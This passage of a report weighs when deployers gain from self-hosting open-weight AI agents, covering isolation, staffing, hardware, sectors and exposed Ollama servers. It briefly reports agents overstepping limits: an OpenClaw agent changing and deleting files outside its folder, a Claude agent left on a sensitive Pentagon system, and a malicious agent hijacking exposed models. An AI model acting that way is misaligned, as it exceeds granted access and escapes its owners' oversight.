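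Isolation can also stop existing work. Several scientific projects lost access to Venado when it moved to a secure network. According to Vox, this was one big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. Few deployers could solve the problem by adding more machines.

Partial isolation has drawbacks too. After the July incident, OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls on its infrastructure. It also paused some training to strengthen security, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

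A company that needs both secrecy and outside contact can divide the work between two agents. The billing company could keep the coding agent and the invoice archive behind an air gap, and write to suppliers through a second agent that has internet access but cannot reach the archive. An employee would carry approved files between them. The connected agent could then leak only what the employee had brought out, but every exchange would have to wait for that employee.

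## Which deployers obtain the benefits

A company that keeps one agent behind an air gap and another outside it needs an employee to carry files between them. The other benefits of self-hosting also depend on having the right staff, and a company can buy the hardware and download the weights without them.

### Four conditions

How much a self-hosting deployer gains depends on four conditions:

1. It has staff who can run the inference engine and install security fixes quickly. Without them, pinning preserves the engine's security flaws along with its behaviour.
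2. It has a test suite, and a rule that nobody changes the weights, engine or harness without running it. Without these, its own engineers can cause the kind of silent change it hoped to avoid.
3. It has someone with the time to read the logs and the authority to act on them. Without that person, the logs help only after a failure that somebody notices anyway.
4. Its tasks tolerate isolation and an older model. If the agent needs the web, or only the strongest models can do the work, the deployer must give up isolation or accept more failures.

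The billing company could meet the second condition with its 300 acceptance tests, and the third with about seven hours of reading a week. Staffing is harder, because a flaw in the engine may become public while the only engineer who understands it is on holiday. A company with good tests and an attentive reviewer, but nobody to run servers, would probably do better to call a provider's snapshot from its own harness.

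The table rates seven kinds of deployer. The ratings are judgements from a limited number of cases and surveys, and individual organisations will differ.

| Deployer | Staff to run and patch the system | Tests and a rule for changes | Someone who reads the logs | Tasks that tolerate isolation and an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence bodies and national laboratories | Usually | Probably, but few details are public | Unclear | Often, because secrecy leaves little choice |
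| Hospitals | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes, for work on existing records |
| Banks | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes, for decisions based on documents |
| Technology firms serving models at scale | Yes | Usually | Not always | Some |
| Ordinary companies | Often not | Varies | Often not | Some |
| Academic researchers | For small models | Usually, within one study | Yes | Usually |
| Hobbyists | Often not | Seldom | Seldom | Yes, for simple tasks |

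### The hardware floor

Before any of this matters, a deployer needs enough memory to hold the weights:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The largest open-weight models have nearly 3 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). At four bits each, 3 trillion parameters take up 1,500 gigabytes. Many of the accelerators used to run these models, such as data-centre GPUs, have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the deployer needs at least 19 of them to hold the weights.

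| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights at four bits | Accelerators with 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | One, mostly empty |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | One, mostly empty |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | One |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| A model at the top of the range | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 19 |

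The engine also needs memory for the text that each agent is working on, so the requirement is higher. Servers often hold eight accelerators each, so 19 accelerators require three servers. To test a patched engine on the same kind of hardware while its live agent keeps working, the company needs three more servers.

The billing company would barely use these machines. Its 1,000 weekly tasks take five minutes each, so a single copy of the model doing them one at a time would finish in 83 hours and be idle for half the week. An engine that handled 20 tasks at once could finish in little more than four hours. A commercial host fills idle time with other customers' requests, which is one reason it can sell access cheaply.

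A small model with eight billion parameters at four bits needs far less hardware. It fits on the graphics card of an ordinary workstation, with room left for the agent's text. Most people who run models at home seem to choose a model like this. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of publicly reachable servers running Ollama, found that 72% of the quantised formats it observed used four bits. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size. A deployer can pin and isolate an agent on such a machine just as well as one on 19 accelerators, but the agent will fail at more tasks. Even the larger Qwen3-32B solved only a fifth to a quarter of the software problems that Bjarnason and colleagues gave it at temperature zero.

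### Open weights on other companies' servers

Because of this hardware requirement, many customers of open-weight models pay someone else to run them. This includes all the customers behind the growth on Vercel's gateway, where open-weight models rose from 7% of tokens in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Price appears to have driven much of that growth, judging by the figures for the months in between. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), open-weight models handled 11% of tokens in April and 29% in June, but received less than 4% of customers' spending in June. An average open-weight token therefore cost at most about a tenth as much as an average closed one. Vercel reported in August that open-weight models handled 36% of tokens in July and received nearly 9% of spending, so their tokens cost about 18% as much as closed ones that month.

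Much of the June total came from DeepSeek, which had 22.6% of all tokens on the gateway that month, up from less than 1% in April. Its June tokens made up more than three quarters of the open-weight share if they all went to its open-weight models.

A few heavy users can also make up a large share of tokens. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers used it to run an open-weight model in production in June.

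A customer that switches from a snapshot of a closed model to a cheap third-party endpoint for an open-weight model may lose control over versions, because third-party hosts had the highest rates of suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring. Self-hosters' requests never pass through a gateway, so gateway figures can't show whether self-hosting is growing or shrinking.

Personal use has the same ambiguity. *Selfhosting my AI chats* (Else, 2026) describes running the chat program Open WebUI on a home server, while the model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, runs at an outside host reached through a gateway called Cortecs.ai. Else chose this setup for privacy and to avoid another subscription, and configured the gateway to use only European hosts that keep no data. One of them charges €0.18 per million input tokens and €0.539 per million output tokens, so €10 would buy about 40 million input tokens plus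 5 million output tokens.

The chats in this arrangement are self-hosted, but Else doesn't claim that the model is. Else controls the interface and where the chat history is kept, while the host reads every message to answer it and can change the engine or replace the model. An agent set up this way would have its own harness log but no data from inside the engine.

### Defence bodies and national laboratories

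Los Alamos already had supercomputers, restricted networks and people to run both when OpenAI's staff installed o3 there. Its scientists have accepted a model that is no longer the newest because they would otherwise have none like it for classified work. The laboratory therefore meets the conditions on staff and suitable tasks. Little is public about who reads o3's logs or what tests a replacement would have to pass.

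Even a defence body may fail to monitor the agents on its systems. If WIRED's disputed report about an Accenture contractor is right, a Claude agent stayed connected to a sensitive Pentagon system for two months. A ministry that bought 19 accelerators would still have to make sure its contractors used them.

Civilian bodies have less need for secrecy and easier tasks. Plone Conference's *AI you control, open source and self-hosted* (2026) announces a talk on self-hosted assistants, based on the developer Eau de Web's work for the European Commission and the United Nations. The assistants use RAG, in which a program retrieves relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. A small model can often answer well from these documents, and a mistake produces a wrong answer that a person can check rather than an action such as deleting an archive.

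### Hospitals

Much hospital work suits a small, isolated model. An agent that extracts findings from radiology reports needs no web access and can do the same job for years. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which open-weight models were competitive with closed ones at this task and at summarising medical evidence.

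Medical researchers still mostly use hosted models. Wolfrath and colleagues used a language model to read the abstracts of 61,077 biomedical papers and counted mentions of the 50 most common models. Of the 8,931 mentions, 77.7% were of commercial models with traceable versions and 12.2% were of open-weight models. The other 10.1% were of products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no scheduled versions that a hospital could pin. These papers describe research, so they are only indirect evidence about what hospitals use in patient care.

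The researchers, who work at the Medical College of Wisconsin, recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights with the paper when work must stay reproducible, as with clinical guidelines and regulatory submissions. For their own count they used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o through Azure, which was sensible for a task they needed to do once. OpenAI will shut down the snapshot on its own service on 14 January 2027, though Azure may follow a different schedule. Once the snapshot is unavailable, anyone checking the count will have to use another model or rely on the records the researchers kept.

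A hospital that uses an agent to make decisions about patients has a stronger reason to keep the model, because it may have to explain a decision years later. But it may not have the staff to run the model itself, in which case a supplier contract that includes version records and rollback may protect patients better than a neglected server.

### Banks

Banks have a head start on tests and rules because model-risk governance already requires them to control changes to their models. Their auditors and compliance staff also read records as part of their jobs. The hash-linked logs in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* are evidence that a lender could keep reliable records of a credit agent, but not that banks generally do.

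Self-hosting adds most when someone may later challenge a single decision, because by then a provider may have retired the model that made it. The applicant in Han's experiment who crossed the cut-off because of a model refresh might bring such a challenge. A lending agent works from the documents in the application, so it loses little by being isolated.

Self-hosting has a smaller advantage for a bank's other agents than for its lending agent. An agent that answers customers' emails needs an outside connection, and one that looks for fraud may need the strongest model available, because criminals adapt. A bank could reasonably self-host the lending agent and use a provider for the others, with the same harness, tests and log for all.

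### Technology firms that serve models at scale

Companies that run models for millions of users have the engineers, the hardware and enough traffic to keep the hardware busy, but they don't always read their logs. For example, OpenAI did not run its automated monitor on the hacking tests of July 2026.

Pinning is also harder for companies that operate at scale. A company that sells access to a model has good reason to keep changing its serving system, whether to make it faster, fix bugs or, as at Parasail, replace a broken machine. If it runs its own billing agent on the servers its customers use, the agent is exposed to every change. To get the benefit of fixed weights and a fixed engine, the company has to set aside a separate copy of the model for the agent, and that copy sits idle for much of the week, as any other deployer's would.

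### Ordinary companies

Self-hosted AI is already common in companies' cloud accounts. *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), by the cloud security company Wiz, examined configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. At least 63% of organisations had a self-hosted model, and at least 81% used an AI service that someone else managed, so many had both.

The 63% of organisations with a self-hosted model is a poor guide to how many have chosen to control the model behind an agent. Of those organisations, 68% got at least some of their models bundled in other companies' software, and 18% got all of them that way. About 11% of all organisations (0.63 × 0.18) therefore hosted models only because a supplier had bundled them, which leaves about 52% that had deployed one directly. Some of the 11% may not know they have a model. A supplier can change a bundled model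 whenever it updates its product, so the company hosts the model but doesn't control which version it runs.

Wiz also reports that at least 57% of organisations had deployed "self-hosted AI agent technologies", but these include frameworks such as LangGraph and Google's ADK. A framework is part of the harness and can call a hosted model as easily as a local one, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations host their own models.

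Red Hat reported that most companies use hosted models for their agents, and it gives two technical reasons why local ones were unreliable at calling tools. Engineers had to choose the right parser, temperature and tool format by hand, and a wrong choice caused failures that were hard to diagnose. Small errors in handling tokens also built up over several turns, so an agent that made two tool calls in a demonstration could fail by the fourth or fifth turn in real use. Red Hat says vLLM's newer defaults deal with the first problem and that it is reducing the second. It also suggests having the agent write short Python programs to call its tools, because open-weight models are better at writing code than at following a rigid format.

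This account is a reason to take the staffing condition seriously. A company with no one who understands parsers and token handling could deploy an agent that fails more often than the hosted one it replaced, and could mistake an error in its own settings for a flaw in the model's weights.

There is much less evidence about daily practice than about installation. Configuration data can show that a model is present, but not whether anyone tests upgrades or reads logs. In a separate 2025 survey by Wiz, 87% of respondents used AI services, and 25% could not see which ones were running. A company that lacks a list of its models can't apply a rule for changes to all of them.

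The available comparisons also don't settle whether self-hosted agents fail less often. Bjarnason and colleagues measured self-hosted and hosted agents, but the two ran different models. DevRev's benchmark compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of who hosts them. To isolate the effect of hosting, someone would have to run the same weights, harness and tasks both on a deployer's own machines and at a host, for several months to give the host time to change something.

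The billing company could run such a trial itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 2,300 tasks on each side. At 1,000 tasks a week, split evenly, that would take nearly five weeks, and the host might not change anything in that time. Detecting a smaller difference would take much longer.

### Academic researchers

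Losses from the retirement of hosted models are best documented among researchers. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. They used an open-weight model to list every model in each paper, then matched the closed ones to their providers' retirement notices. The lists were about 95% accurate in a manual check of 100 papers.

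Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, providers had deprecated at least one model version used in 71.6% of them and shut down at least one used in 34.3%. In 1,348 papers, or about 6.6%, providers had shut down every closed model used, so nobody can rerun any of the closed-model experiments through an official service. If only some of the models were shut down, the experiments can still be repeated in part.

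Wolfrath and colleagues found a similar problem in biomedical papers, where 42% of model mentions involved a model that the provider had retired before publication or had scheduled for retirement within two years of it. Peer review alone can take longer than a model stays available. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for about 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that named it appeared after its retirement. The 42% figure is probably too low now, because the researchers' data listed no retirement date for GPT-4o, the second most common model, and OpenAI has since set one for the model's August 2024 snapshot.

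A study that runs open-weight models on someone else's server can still lose access to them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how consistently eight open-weight models described the structure of a prompt, and ran all of them through one commercial endpoint. Within ten weeks, the host had withdrawn four of them. One of the four, Gemma 3 12B, needs only 6 gigabytes of memory when quantized to four bits, so a researcher with a single workstation could have kept it running indefinitely.

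Sarkar also could not confirm why all 27 logged attempts to use DeepSeek-V3.1 had failed. Sarkar first concluded that the model was inaccessible, but a later audit found that the likely cause was a time limit in Sarkar's own program. By then the host had retired the model, so Sarkar could not repeat the calls with a longer limit and withdrew the conclusion. A laboratory that ran the model itself could have done this test in an afternoon, but it would have needed at least five accelerators.

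Model retirement is only one obstacle to reproducing research. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat software-engineering studies that used commercial models and could not fully reproduce any of them. Deprecated models were the only cause of failure specific to language models. Other causes included incomplete materials, and eight studies didn't name the model they used. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. Researchers who don't record the exact version of a closed model might not record it for a self-hosted model either.

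Self-hosting is often cheap for researchers who keep records. The median open-weight model in Dong and colleagues' papers has 8 billion parameters. Use of larger models is more concentrated in a few institutions. The Gini index is 0 when all institutions have an equal share of use and approaches 1 when a single institution has all of it. In 2026, it was 0.90 for open-weight models above 70 billion parameters and 0.82 to 0.83 for those of up to 10 billion. A university without a large cluster can therefore preserve a small model but may have to rent access to a big one.

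Some studies cannot switch to an open-weight model because they are about a particular hosted model. Dong and colleagues ask researchers in this position to plan for the model's retirement. They can publish its raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report how it performs, or state that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly. Published outputs let others check the analysis without the model, just as a company can test a new harness on recorded replies.

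### Hobbyists

A hobbyist can easily meet the fourth condition, since an agent that sorts photographs or drafts notes doesn't need the best model and usually doesn't need the internet. Whether a hobbyist meets the other conditions depends on how much spare time they have.

Running the model at home does not isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises one user's test of an OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini, using a local model with 4 billion parameters. The agent could run shell commands and could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. OpenClaw's security check had warned that sandboxing was off while web access was on. The owner controlled the weights, the engine, the harness and the hardware, but had less protection than a company that runs a hosted model's commands in a proper sandbox.

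### Servers left open to the internet

Outsiders can see failures of basic maintenance. The services Censys and Shodan send requests to public internet addresses and identify the software at each one from its replies. Their results for AI software vary greatly depending on what they count.

The newest broad count is from Censys (2026), which covered 43 AI tools in July 2026. The other sources cover only Ollama. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack (2026) searched Shodan in April, and longform.social (2026), a security publication, compared Shodan's results with Censys's in May. SentinelLABS, working with Censys, counted every Ollama server they saw over 293 days. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeats an estimate by the security company Cyera.

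| Source | What it counted | When | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools | July 2026 | Over 294,000 |
| Cyera, reported by ThaiCERT | Exposed Ollama servers | May 2026 | Over 300,000 |
| longform.social | Exposed Ollama servers | 11 May 2026 | 25,000 to 30,000 |
| insecurestack | Exposed Ollama servers | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama servers seen at least once | 293 days of scanning | 175,108 |

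The counts by SentinelLABS and insecurestack are more compatible than they look. Of SentinelLABS's 175,108 servers, 36% appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. That core is close to the number insecurestack found in a single search. Cyera's estimate is much harder to reconcile with the others. Some apparent servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. *Ollama Drama*, a 2025 analysis by Censys, excluded machines with suspiciously many services and was left with about 10,600.

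Counts of exposed agents also differ. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026, and Censys counted 63,070 on 31 March. Between those dates, SecurityScorecard reported 135,000, and longform.social attributes the difference to method and timing. An exposed OpenClaw agent does not necessarily run on a self-hosted model, because OpenClaw can also call a provider's model.

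Censys's 294,000 addresses have a tool that answers from the internet, but some of those tools may ask for a login. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can open it to everyone by changing one setting, and it doesn't then ask for a password. To see what was running, insecurestack sent requests without credentials to a sample of 254 servers in the European Union, and they returned their lists of models. Between 8% and 12% were processing a request at the time.

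An open Ollama server undermines the main reason for self-hosting. Anyone who finds it can delete a model, download another onto the machine or create one with hidden instructions. In a test on its own server, insecurestack confirmed that deleting a model required no password. If the billing agent used such a server, a stranger with worse motives than a provider's could silently replace the model that had passed its 300 tests, even though it ran on the company's own hardware.

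Exposed servers also tend to be out of date. In an undated scan, Malware Patrol sampled 4,400 Ollama servers and found the latest stable version on only about 7%. The flaw that ThaiCERT described in May lets an attacker read parts of a server's memory without logging in. Nearly half of the servers SentinelLABS studied advertised that their models could call tools, so an intruder may be able to do more than generate text at the owner's expense.

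Attackers look for these machines. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes three months of sustained attacks on decoys running popular AI programs. Some attackers wanted the access keys that such programs often store for hosted models, and others installed software to mine cryptocurrency. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* on a malicious agent that was searching for exposed models to hijack.

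These scans cannot measure how well self-hosters in general look after their systems, because a model behind a firewall does not respond to a scan and the best-run deployments therefore never appear in the data. If 25,000 open Ollama servers are part of a total of 250,000, one in ten owners has made a serious mistake, but if the total is 5 million, only one in 200 has. The scans also reveal little about the owners. From outside, insecurestack could not distinguish a student's project from a server that processes customer data for a regulated company.

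At least 80% of the cloud environments Wiz examined had an MCP server, a related kind of software that connects models to tools, and 5% of those environments had one that faced the internet. Most of these organisations had therefore kept their servers private, though Wiz's customers pay for security software and are probably more careful than average.

A deployer can find out which group it belongs to in a minute by using a computer outside its network to request the list of models from its Ollama server. If the server returns the list, the deployer should block outside access, check every file against its hash and run the acceptance tests again.
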